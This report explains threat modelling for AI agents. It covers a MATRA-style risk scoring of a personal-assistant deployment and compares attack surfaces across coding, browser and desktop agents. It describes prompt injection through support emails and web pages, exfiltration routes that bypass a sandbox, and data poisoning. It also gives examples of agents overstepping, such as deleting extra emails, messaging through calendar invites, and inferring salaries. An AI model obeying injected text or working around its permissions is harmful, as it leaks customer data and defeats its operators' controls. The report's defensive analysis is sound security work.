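# Threat modelling for autonomous AI agents: describing the environment, limiting the scope and revising priorities

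## What a threat model is and how AI agents change it

A threat model is a structured description of a system, what could go wrong with it, who or what could cause that, and which dangers to deal with first. The practice comes from computer security. Microsoft has had written methods for it since 1999, as Shostack recounts in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), and engineers prefer to do it early, while the design is still easy to change. Threat modelling now also has to cover AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. Several of the older definitions fit agents poorly, so this section first shows how they apply to ordinary software.

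### The vocabulary, on a booking website

Take a dental practice whose patients book appointments online. They log in, pick a free slot and, if they want, leave a note about what hurts. A database stores the bookings, phone numbers and treatment records, and an outside company sends reminders by text message.

An asset is something whose loss, exposure or alteration would matter, such as the treatment records or the appointment calendar. In *The threats to our products*, a paper for Microsoft's product teams, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A stranger reading a patient's records fits that definition, and so does a failing disk that wipes the calendar. A vulnerability is a flaw that makes it possible for a threat to occur. For example, the site might check that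 a visitor has logged in but not whose records the visitor opens. An attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit such a flaw. Kohnfelder and Garg's definitions therefore require malicious intent for an attack but not for a threat, a distinction that becomes important with AI agents.

Risk combines the likelihood of a threat with the severity of its result. The practice might lose an hour of bookings twice a year with little harm, while one leak of treatment records could ruin it, so the leak may well deserve more of the budget even though it is rarer. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes threat modelling of this kind as a form of risk assessment.

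A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. One runs between a patient's browser and the dental practice's server, because the practice cannot predict what a browser will send. NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the dental practice, these include the login page, the note field, the staff accounts and the link to the reminder company.

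### Shostack's four questions

Adam Shostack, who led the design of a version of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, organised the work around four questions: "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going to ..." and "Did we do a good job?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Shostack says he arrived at the wording between 2006 and 2014 and warns against rephrasing it.

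Answering the first question means describing the system. Everything later depends on that description, because nobody can list what might go wrong with a connection it omits. Shostack chose "working on" over "building" because "building" implies that a team must analyse the whole product, including parts that it finished long ago and would find expensive to change. He also holds that every threat model has a perspective, so the team behind a mobile app and the team behind its servers may each model their own half if they are open about it. He concedes that some threats appear only in the combined system, but he thinks that as the view gets larger, teams can act on a smaller share of the findings. This advice is sensible for a development team with a deadline, but it suits agents less well because an agent may wander into parts of an organisation that no team is currently working on.

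A repair is only one possible answer to the third question. The dental practice could add the missing check on whose records a visitor opens (mitigation), stop keeping treatment records on the website (elimination), buy insurance (transfer) or live with the risk (acceptance). The fourth question covers whether the exercise found and reduced real problems and whether it was worth the effort. Shostack suggests also considering this over time, for instance by checking whether incident reports become fewer or less severe.

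### Diagrams, categories and trees

To answer the first question, teams often draw a data flow diagram. It shows the people and outside systems that supply or receive data, the processes that handle it, the stores that keep it and the flows that connect them, with trust boundaries drawn across the flows. Course notes from Edinburgh Napier University add that every flow must start or end at a process. This rule catches many mistakes, such as a line drawn straight from a patient to the database, which leaves out the program between them.

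STRIDE helps with the second question. Kohnfelder and Garg coined the name from six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or passing for somebody else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, where a user can deny an action and no record proves otherwise
- information disclosure
- denial of service, which makes a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, where someone gains more rights than they should have

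Their paper appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and, according to Shostack in *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not publicly available for more than a decade. Microsoft's later method, which Shostack describes, applied the six categories to each element of a data flow diagram in turn.

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, which is the root, and branches into the ways of reaching it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a physical safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the door open, learn the combination or arrange a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so an OR node joins them. To overhear the combination, however, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so an AND node joins those two steps. Each step is a sub-goal, or an "attack objective" in the MATRA method.

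The tree becomes useful once the analyst assigns values to the leaves and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person so well that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because threatening the person would then be cheaper. The analyst could not have seen this from the bribery branch alone. Schneier adds that the values change as attacks become easier and information improves, and that the analyst can then recalculate the tree.

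### The parts of an agent

Now suppose the dental practice hands its mailbox to an AI agent that will answer patients and move their appointments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, defined agent systems in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Under that definition, an agent system has at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. It may also contain several sub-agents and run with little or no human oversight.

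The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. Its instructions come from the developer, the practice ("be polite, never give medical advice") and whoever sets the task. The tools are functions that let it read mail, search the calendar and send replies. The memory keeps notes between sessions, such as which patients prefer mornings. Credentials are the passwords or access keys the tools use to log in to the mail server and the calendar. Other agents may take over parts of the job, such as handling questions about insurance. The scaffolding, often called the harness, connects these parts and runs the loop.

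Suppose a patient emails to ask for a later appointment on Tuesday. The harness combines the instructions, the saved notes and the new email into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to search Tuesday's calendar. The harness checks that the agent may use the calendar tool, runs the search with the practice's credentials and adds the free slots to the text. The model then receives the longer text and outputs its next request, perhaps to move the booking, and the loop continues until it outputs a finished reply. People call this reading, deciding and acting, and each action changes what the agent reads next.

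### Prompt injection

Everything the model reads arrives as text, including the practice's instructions and the patient's email. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. An email that looks like a routine request might also contain a line telling the agent to send tomorrow's patient list to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction, the harness will send the list using the practice's valid credentials, and the mail server will record an ordinary message from an authorised account. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from outside content and the user may never see it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its reply to CAISI that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside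 it.

The weakness resembles cases that Kohnfelder and Garg listed under elevation of privilege, in which a trusted process runs untrusted data as if it were code. Programmers can keep data and code apart in conventional software, but a model has no comparable partition between the text it should obey and the text it should only read. The trust boundary that once lay between browser and server therefore now falls inside the model's input.

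An agent's tools, memory and sub-agents add further risks. According to Anthropic, each added tool enlarges the attack surface, and a task with many steps offers many points of injection. If an agent has memory, an attacker can plant misleading content in a document that the agent summarises and saves, and the harm may come long after the content has passed the checks on incoming text. A tool on a remote server can work safely until the practice approves it, then change. Where several agents work together, a parent agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's report more than raw outside data, so it may trust hostile text that a sub-agent has passed on. Anthropic said it drew these dangers from its own research and simulated attacks, which show what is possible but not how often attackers try it.

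How much damage a lapse causes depends heavily on things outside the model. Anthropic separates four layers: the model, its tools, the harness and the environment in which the agent runs. A model that follows an injected instruction in a closed test area with few permissions does little harm, but the same lapse may be disastrous if the agent has access to stored passwords. A threat model that describes only the AI model therefore misses most of what determines the outcome. It also has to cover the operating environment, which means everything the agent can read, reach, change or be influenced by, including networks, accounts, data, people and other agents. The attack surface needs a wider definition than NIST's, which starts from an attacker at the edge of a system. For an agent, the attack surface is the set of routes by which something in the environment can lead the agent to cause harm,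 and some of these routes need no attacker.

### Three origins of harm

On 8 January 2026, CAISI published a request for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's accompanying announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, groups the risks specific to agents by where they begin.

The first origin is hostile data, and the standard example is indirect prompt injection. The second is an insecure model, such as one affected by data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the model's training data. The dental practice could buy such a model in good faith and connect it without making any mistake. The third is a model that takes harmful actions even though nobody has fed it anything hostile. The announcement describes two ways this can happen. The first is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of an objective in a way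 its author did not intend. For example, the practice's agent might archive emails unread if asked to reduce the number of unanswered ones. The second is misaligned objectives, in which a model pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not want.

The full request uses slightly different groups. In it, NIST puts data poisoning in the same group as hostile data, as an attack at training time, and limits the second group to models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that somebody built in deliberately. The announcement's grouping is more convenient for an organisation that buys its model, because it separates what reaches the agent in use from problems the model already had on delivery.

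### The agent as a threat source

A threat source is whoever or whatever could start the harm. With hostile data or a poisoned model, an investigator who traces events backwards should eventually reach the person who wrote the email or corrupted the training material. In the third case, the trail ends at the agent. The user asked for something harmless, the tools worked and the credentials were valid, but the model chose an action that did damage. A threat model that lists only outsiders and dishonest insiders as threat sources does not cover this case.

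Anthropic gave CAISI deliberately mundane examples. In the first, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one. In the second, an agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent without access to the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters in shared storage and public information, all of which it was allowed to read. These are illustrations, not reports of incidents, and they come from a company that sells agents and that warned in the same reply against overly prescriptive approaches. Still, they do not depend on exotic assumptions about a model's nature or goals.

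Sceptics would call this an ordinary software fault rather than a new category of threat. On the definitions alone, they have a good case. Kohnfelder and Garg had already allowed for threats without malice, and described "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted supplier violates a user's privacy, intentionally or not. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common position among those who answered CAISI was to extend existing frameworks. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues reported wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

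An agent causes harm differently from a faulty program. The program tends to fail in the same place whenever the same conditions recur, and a programmer can find the line and correct it. The agent with the calendar invitation found another route when the first was blocked. In that respect it resembles Schneier's thief more than a failing disk, though it needs no ill will. Looking for a path that nobody spelled out is also what makes an agent useful. Anthropic observes that whether such a path is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see.

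Filtering hostile text helps only when hostile text causes the failure. Narrow permissions help against all three origins because they limit what the agent can reach when something fails, but they would have stopped the salary calculation only if somebody had foreseen that particular combination of permitted documents. An attack tree can keep the same root, such as "treatment records reach an outsider", whoever or whatever causes it, but the values on its leaves need more thought. Schneier advised analysts to match the tree to the attacker's skill, access, money and aversion to risk. Skill and access still apply to an agent, but a bribe of $20,000 does not, so the modeller instead needs evidence about what the agent tends to do when it meets an obstacle. The agent's skill can also change without the practice doing anything. If the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one, a branch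 that the analyst marked "impossible" may become possible even though the tools, credentials and diagram stay the same.

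## A complete threat model of one personal assistant

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. According to the survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), most security studies of it look at particular attacks or single components. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) instead models a whole deployment, from the developer's chat window to the production database behind it. The deployment is invented but based on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. The paper includes its scales and matrices, so readers can redo the arithmetic and see where a different judgement would change the result.

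MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) adapts the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), which NIST published in 2012 for federal information systems, long before agents of this kind existed. The guide lets organisations choose their methods, and Van hamme and colleagues begin with impact. The analyst first asks which losses would hurt the business, then works backwards to whoever or whatever could cause them. A flaw that leads to no serious loss gets little attention, however clever the attack. The work has four stages: system analysis, impact assessment, attack trees and risk scoring.

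### Describing the system

The developer works alone, runs a small online booking platform for businesses and uses OpenClaw on a personal workstation. Most instructions reach the agent through the chat app Telegram. The developer might ask it to check the latest sign-ups or find out why a customer is getting errors. A community-made plugin lets it read and answer customers' support emails. The agent can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), browse the web, edit files, send messages and keep long-term memories. Its model is Anthropic's Claude.

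The business depends on one database of customers, bookings and invoices. The public website, the program that processes payments and the reporting dashboard all use it. The agent queries it through the shell. The agent's working folder holds the platform's source code and a file with the production database password and the keys to outside services. OpenClaw can run tools in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, but the sandbox is off by default, and Van hamme and colleagues leave it off at first.

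The analyst draws a data flow diagram from these facts. Its centre is the gateway, a program that passes data between the chat and email channels, the AI model and the tools. The analyst identifies seven assets from it: the credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the agent application itself, the production database and the platform's end users. The end users count as an asset because the agent writes to them in the developer's name, so whoever controls the agent can exploit the users' trust to get their passwords.

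The email plugin does not fit the trust boundary that OpenClaw's maintainers draw. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, one gateway should serve a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. By that reasoning, every customer who writes to support shares authority over the production database. The maintainers advise operators to assume that somebody can manipulate the model and to limit the resulting damage. Yet for a single trusted operator, shell commands run without an approval prompt by default. The maintainers also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack gets past a policy, a login check or the sandbox. A leak that could ruin the developer may therefore not count as a vulnerability in OpenClaw, which is a good reason for the developer to model this deployment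 instead of relying on the maintainers' view of the product.

### From seven assets to nine impact scenarios

NIST's catalogue of threat sources covers outsiders, insiders, organised groups, competitors, suppliers, partners, customers and nation states, with a separate class for accidents. The analyst keeps a source only if it has a credible motive and a realistic way in. For the booking platform, Van hamme and colleagues keep four:

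- a malicious customer with low technical capability, who can write to the support address
- a competitor with moderate capability, who is after the customer database or the source code and can use email or doctored web pages
- an opportunistic outsider with low to moderate capability, who relies on web pages that the agent happens to visit
- accidents, in which the agent's own error does the damage

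The analyst then applies the same test to each pairing of a source with a scenario and drops any that lacks a motive or a path. Van hamme and colleagues state this rule but do not list the pairings it removed. Nation states and insiders were probably dropped as sources because a small booking platform offers a government little and a lone developer has no staff. Suppliers are harder to dismiss, because the email plugin is itself a community extension. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model by the project's community, puts malicious extensions from the project's marketplace in its top priority class. Such extensions run with the agent's privileges, and none of the four sources, as Van hamme and colleagues describe them, would deliver one.

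For each asset, the analyst asks the developer how badly the business would suffer from a loss of confidentiality (somebody reads it), integrity (somebody or something alters it) or availability (nobody can use it). The impact is graded low, moderate or high. Low means limited harm and a quick recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources. High means major disruption, or serious financial or reputational loss, and a slow or impossible recovery.

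Seven assets and three kinds of harm make 21 combinations, of which twelve receive a rating. The nine scenarios below cover ten of those, because the phishing scenario covers two. The two without a scenario are an outage of the agent itself, with Moderate impact, and tampering with the workspace files, with High impact. Leaving out the tampering is odd, because the agent can edit source code that the developer will later deploy.

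| | Impact scenario | Asset | Impact of an attack | Impact of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keys to outside services leak | Credentials | High | Low |
| 2 | Customers or contacts receive unauthorised messages | Messaging accounts | High | Moderate |
| 3 | Source code or secrets leak | Workspace files | High | – |
| 4 | False content enters the long-term memory | Memory | Moderate | Moderate |
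| 5 | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | Database | High | High |
| 6 | Customer data and booking records leak | Database | High | – |
| 7 | A configuration change weakens security controls | Agent application | High | Moderate |
| 8 | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | Database | High | Moderate |
| 9 | Messages from the agent trick customers out of their data | End users | High | – |

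A dash means that Van hamme and colleagues considered the combination inapplicable. The dash for the customer-data leak is hard to accept, because an agent that answers support email could put one customer's details into a reply to another without any attacker. Where the two columns differ, a scenario takes the higher rating, which affects one of the scores.

### Building the trees

Each scenario becomes the root of an attack tree like Schneier's. The levels below the root are sub-goals, general techniques for reaching each sub-goal, and the specific routes by which each technique could work in this system. For example, a support email is one route for the technique of indirect prompt injection. The analyst finds techniques in public catalogues, including those of OWASP, a software security foundation, and MITRE, a US research organisation. To find the routes, the analyst follows the arrows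 that cross trust boundaries in the data flow diagram.

Every scenario for the booking platform has two sub-goals, and both must succeed. In an attack, the first is to make the agent obey the attacker. The second depends on the harm. For a leak, the agent must send data out; for tampering, it must carry out an unauthorised action; and for an outage, it must use excessive resources. In an accident, an unexpected error by the model replaces the attacker's manipulation. The second sub-goal is still necessary, because a faulty command changes nothing if the database rejects it or if it only reads data.

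The analyst leaves out routes that are irrelevant to a scenario, so a tree about tampering does not include ways of sending data out.

### The scoring rule

A route gets its likelihood in two steps. First the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the route demands. Van hamme and colleagues call the result the capability fit:

| Attacker's capability | Low skill needed | Moderate skill needed | High skill needed |
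|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

Then the analyst estimates the residual likelihood, which is the chance that the route works despite the existing safeguards, and combines it with the capability fit:

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
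| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

Accidents involve no attacker skill to compare, so the analyst estimates how likely the error is in itself. The result can never be higher than that estimate, however weak the safeguards are.

The values then move up the tree. Within each sub-goal, the analyst takes the likeliest route, on the assumption that an attacker will choose the easiest one. Across the sub-goals, the analyst takes the lowest of those values, because the harm needs all of them. Written as a formula, with *g* for a sub-goal and *r* for a route that serves it:

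scenario likelihood = min over *g* ( max over *r* in *g* ( likelihood of *r* ) )

The last step combines this likelihood with the impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

Each score is the product of grades of 1, 2 or 3. The scores only rank the scenarios, so one that scores 9 is not necessarily three times as dangerous as one that scores 3.

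### The customer-data leak

In the sixth scenario, a customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records and sends them out, all in a single turn, so the developer has no chance to step in.

The first sub-goal, getting the agent to obey, has a High likelihood because the support mailbox exists to receive messages from outsiders, and writing a convincing one doesn't take much technical skill. The second sub-goal is also High because the agent can send data out by shell command, by email or through a link or other web content in its Telegram reply. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, so it is High. The impact is also High because disclosing personal data has regulatory consequences, so the score in the matrix is 9.

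Suppose the developer now switches on a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox, with no network connection. Shell commands inside it cannot reach the internet, so the residual likelihood of that route drops to Low. The score remains 9 because the second sub-goal takes the value of its most likely route, and two other routes are still open. The email tool runs in the gateway, which runs on the computer itself, outside the container. The agent's Telegram replies also leave through the gateway, and Telegram automatically loads some web content when it displays a reply, which can carry data out without the user clicking anything.

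The container didn't stop the data from leaving because the developer put it around the tools that run commands, and the data left through the tools that send messages. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the same layout, with tools inside the sandbox and the gateway on the host. In September 2026, OpenClaw still listed the gateway process as unsandboxed. A developer who skipped the data flow diagram could easily have thought that "sandbox on, network off" solved the problem.

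"Sandbox on" can also mean several things. By default, an OpenClaw container has no network and cannot see the agent's working folder, which holds the database password. These defaults would make the agent safer, but it probably could not query the bookings, and so could not do much of its job. Van hamme and colleagues assume that the database stays reachable, because the database tool could not work otherwise. They therefore scored a container with an opening to the database.

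To lower the score, the developer has to address the remaining ways data can leave. Van hamme and colleagues propose a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites data-carrying links in the agent's replies. With both in place, they rate every way out as Low. The second sub-goal then falls to Low, and Low likelihood with High impact gives 3. The first sub-goal is as likely as before, so the agent may still obey the hidden instructions, but it should have no way to deliver the records. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* similarly recommends a list of permitted web addresses and a confirmation step before the agent writes to a new recipient.

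The list of recipients has a weakness that the score of 3 does not reflect. The attacker is a customer, so if the list includes customers, the agent can hand over the stolen records in an ordinary reply, and that one route is enough to return the score to 9. Excluding customers would prevent the agent from sending the support replies that are part of its work. The developer might do better to restrict each lookup to the records of the customer who wrote in, so that the agent never holds other customers' data while it reads the hostile email.

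The score also depends on how the analyst rates the skill each way out requires. In the second matrix, a route with a High capability fit cannot score below Moderate, even with an excellent safeguard. Because the customer's capability is low, the sub-goal is rated Low only if every way out requires at least moderate skill. If the analyst rates even one way out as easy, the score is 6.

### Corrupted bookings and an overloaded database

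The eighth scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the unpaid condition, so the database cancels paid bookings of that age too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed payments and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. As in Anthropic's example of deleting too many emails, the request is harmless and the credentials are valid.

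Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of such an error by the model as Moderate. The likelihood of the second sub-goal, that the faulty command changes data, is High because the agent is allowed to write to any table. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, which combined with High impact gives a score of 6. If the agent logs in to the database with a read-only role, the likelihood of the second sub-goal drops to Low and the score to 3.

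The score of 6 depends on the special rule for accidents. An attacker's route with Moderate fit and High residual likelihood would be rated High, and treating this accident the same way would raise the score to 9. Van hamme and colleagues instead cap an accident's rating at the likelihood of the error itself, which is sensible because weak safeguards do not make a model err more often. They explain the rule in the caption to the attack tree, so someone who applied only the published matrices would miss it.

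A second problem is the impact rating. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental corruption of the database as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High. The scenario uses the higher rating, so the accident's score is based on the damage an attacker would do. Rated Moderate, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only role. However, the false refunds and cancellations in their example look closer to High than to Moderate, so the Moderate rating may need correcting. In either case, an analyst who ranks accidents alongside attacks should score each with its own impact.

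The read-only role also prevents the agent from changing records, which the developer had asked it to do. Van hamme and colleagues mention another safeguard, in which the database holds each change until a person confirms it. The agent can then still do the task, but the safeguard works only if the developer reads the proposed change carefully enough to notice a missing condition.

OpenClaw's own draft threat model has no place for the corrupted bookings. It is organised by attack technique and covers only adversarial threats, although it states that nothing is explicitly out of scope. It could list many more attacks on the product than MATRA does and still miss an error that follows from a routine request.

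In the fifth scenario, a competitor attacks the same database by hiding an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query so heavy that bookings and payments stop for every customer. Both sub-goals and the impact are rated High, which gives a score of 9. Limits on query time, query resource use and the number of database connections lower the score to 3. Under the published matrices, however, it falls that far only if causing an overload takes high skill, because a competitor of moderate capability has a High fit for anything easier. If the analyst thinks moderate skill is enough, the score falls only to 6.

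The container does not protect the database from overload or corruption, because the agent needs access to the database for its ordinary work. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to operate where the harm occurs, which is in the database for these two scenarios and in the messaging tools for the leak.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Eight of the nine scenarios have High impact. Van hamme and colleagues attribute this to the agent's broad attack surface and the sensitivity of what it can reach, which is believable for a business with one developer and one database. But giving so many scenarios the same impact weakens the ranking. A scenario with High impact can score only 3, 6 or 9, so the order among the eight depends entirely on likelihood. Leaked keys and leaked customer data also get the same grade, although the developer can replace a key but can't take back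 personal data. A fourth grade, or a ranking of the eight by how hard it would be to recover, would give the developer more information for setting priorities.

The likelihood ratings rest most on opinion. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that they are expert judgement, but argue that deliberately coarse grades limit the subjectivity and that anybody can inspect the rating of each node in the tree. Both points are fair, and the checks above were possible only because they published their matrices. But with coarse grades, a single changed judgement can move a score from 3 to 6. They also do not say what period a likelihood covers, and an error that is unlikely in any one request may be close to certain over a year of daily requests. NIST cautioned in 2012 that risk assessments are often not precise measurements and that they reflect the skill of the people who do them.

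Van hamme and colleagues suggest calibrating the ratings with attack tests or operational logs. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) provides some suitable data from 205 test cases on OpenClaw, run once with GPT-5.4 mini and once with Kimi-K2.5. With both models, OpenClaw defended itself poorly when taking in material and when updating its stored state, which fits MATRA's High rating for prompt injection. Other categories gave very different results. With GPT-5.4 mini, none of the 14 cases in the category "resource development" succeeded, and with Kimi-K2.5, 6 of the 28 attempts to evade defences did. Such figures can reveal that a rating is badly wrong, but they can't replace it, because the tests grouped attacks by technique and used other models, whereas the developer needs to know how likely one route is to work against Claude behind this platform's own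 safeguards.

Demonstrated attacks are another kind of evidence. In its investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) reports that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to make the agent run unrestricted commands and to plant lasting instructions in its later prompts. This proves that the route exists, but not that anyone is likely to use it against a small booking platform. MITRE adds that an attacker who has compromised the agent could change its configuration, turn off user confirmation and escape the sandbox. In the MATRA model, weakened controls are a separate scenario, the seventh. If that scenario occurred, the safeguards that justify the low ratings in the other trees might be gone, so the nine scores are less independent than a list of them suggests.

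The scoring rule can underestimate or overestimate risk. If four independent routes lead to the same sub-goal and each has a 40% chance of success, the rule gives 40%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If a harm needs two independent sub-goals, each with a 50% chance, the rule gives 50%, but both succeed only 25% of the time. The overestimate may be small for prompt injection, since an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction to look up the records will probably obey the next one to send them.

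Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge only the underestimate, which they say can arise when several moderate paths interact. As a partial remedy, they also look at the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible routes together, and they leave a formal way of combining uncertain routes to later work. Looking at the full attack surface is useful in practice. When the container blocked the shell route, the developer had removed one of the ways out, but the score stayed at 9. A developer who looked only at the score might conclude that the container was useless and drop it just before closing the other routes, when it would begin to affect the score.

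They also admit that a tree can contain only what the analyst knows or the catalogues list. They respond that the structure makes gaps easy to locate, because when somebody discovers a new technique, the analyst can see at once which sub-goals and scenarios it affects and rescore them. This works for a technique that belongs under an existing sub-goal, but not for the malicious extension or the accidental disclosure of customer data, because no tree starts from either of them.

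Van hamme and colleagues leave separate privacy modelling and multi-agent systems to others. Privacy matters for a system full of personal data and has established methods of its own. They tried MATRA on only one system, with a single agent, and expect that the method may need extending to follow an attack from one agent to the next when several agents exchange messages. The booking platform example does not show how well the trees would work for such attacks, or how much the ratings would differ for the same agent in another operating environment.

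## One model in several settings: how the attack surface changes

The setting determines a model's attack surface, because it determines who can put text in front of the model and what the agent can then do. Suppose the dental practice buys access to one AI model and uses it for three jobs.

The first job is repairing the booking website. A coding agent works on a copy of the site's source code in a container with no internet connection. Outsiders can still hide instructions in some of what it reads, because the copy includes third-party libraries and error reports from patients. But an agent that obeys them can do little damage. The developer can discard a ruined copy and reject a change that contains a security flaw. The harm lasts only if nobody notices the flaw and the code goes live.

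The second job is handling correspondence and ordering supplies. A browser agent does this in a browser already logged in to the practice's webmail, booking system and supplier accounts. It reads search results, adverts, patients' emails and shared documents. Browser agents can visit web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences one can exploit all of these actions. On each site where it is logged in, the agent can do whatever the account holder can do, including things the job never requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential does not determine which actions are authorised. The practice cannot recall an email, though it can move an appointment back and perhaps cancel an order the same day.

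For the third job, general office work, a desktop agent operates the reception computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It can access everything the browser agent can, plus the computer's files and programs. Even a chat message that pops up in a corner of the screen is now an input. The agent can delete files, install programs and change the backup settings. Deleted files can be restored from a backup, unless the agent has already damaged it.

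### Counting the routes

For hostile text to cause harm, the agent has to read it and then do something consequential. If outsiders can write to *m* of the agent's inputs and the agent can take *n* consequential actions, there are at most *m* × *n* routes, each pairing one input with one action. The lists below are invented to illustrate the count, and a real analyst would probably find more inputs and more actions.

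| Agent | Inputs that outsiders can write to | Consequential actions | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, offline container | 2: outside libraries, error reports | 1: change code that may go live | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Browser, logged in | 4: web pages, adverts, emails, shared documents | 5: send an email, place an order, change a booking, post a public reply, change account settings | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Desktop | 6: the browser's four, downloaded files, chat notifications | 8: the browser's five, delete files, install a program, change the backups | 6 × 8 = 48 |

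The routes can be laid out as a grid, with inputs as rows and actions as columns. The browser agent has 4 × 5 = 20 routes. If it no longer reads patients' emails, the grid loses a row and 3 × 5 = 15 routes remain. If the practice takes away its ability to order instead, the grid loses a column and 4 × 4 = 16 remain. Doing both leaves 12. Adding a chat app that the agent can both read and write in adds a row and a column, which increases the original 20 routes to 30.

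The agent can make mistakes without hostile input, so its own mistakes add a row, bringing the total to (*m* + 1) × *n*. For the browser agent the total is 25, including five from its own mistakes that no input filter can remove.

The count is an upper limit because some pairs may not connect, for example if the practice approves every order by hand. It also gives every route equal weight, although a route that ends in a leaked treatment record matters more than several that end in a misplaced appointment. Cutting 20 routes to 12 does not cut the risk by 40%, since an attacker needs only one. As with the OpenClaw container, the score may not change until the last easy route is removed. The count is most useful before a team connects a new tool or login, when it can show how many routes the change would add.

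### What tests in different settings have found

Kumar, Lau and colleagues ran an early test of harmful requests from the user, rather than hidden instructions from outsiders. They tested whether a model that refuses such requests in a chat also refuses them when it operates a browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that on their benchmark, BrowserART, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The 74% was for plain requests, and a combination of attacks raised it to 100%. So the refusals that GPT-4o had learned for conversation mostly did not carry over to the browser. However, GPT-4o is an old model and these figures are out of date. In a different test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks on a desktop without added safeguards.

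Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives prompt injection results in three settings. In the coding test, Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, trained on 40 scenarios against earlier models and then had 200 attempts at each. In the desktop test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and trained on those directly. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each.

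The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without added safeguards and then with them. For coding and desktop work, the safeguards were "probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For the browser, Anthropic used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions. All figures are for models with extended thinking, which wrote out their reasoning before acting.

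| Model | Coding: without / with probes | Desktop: without / with probes | Browser: without / with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |

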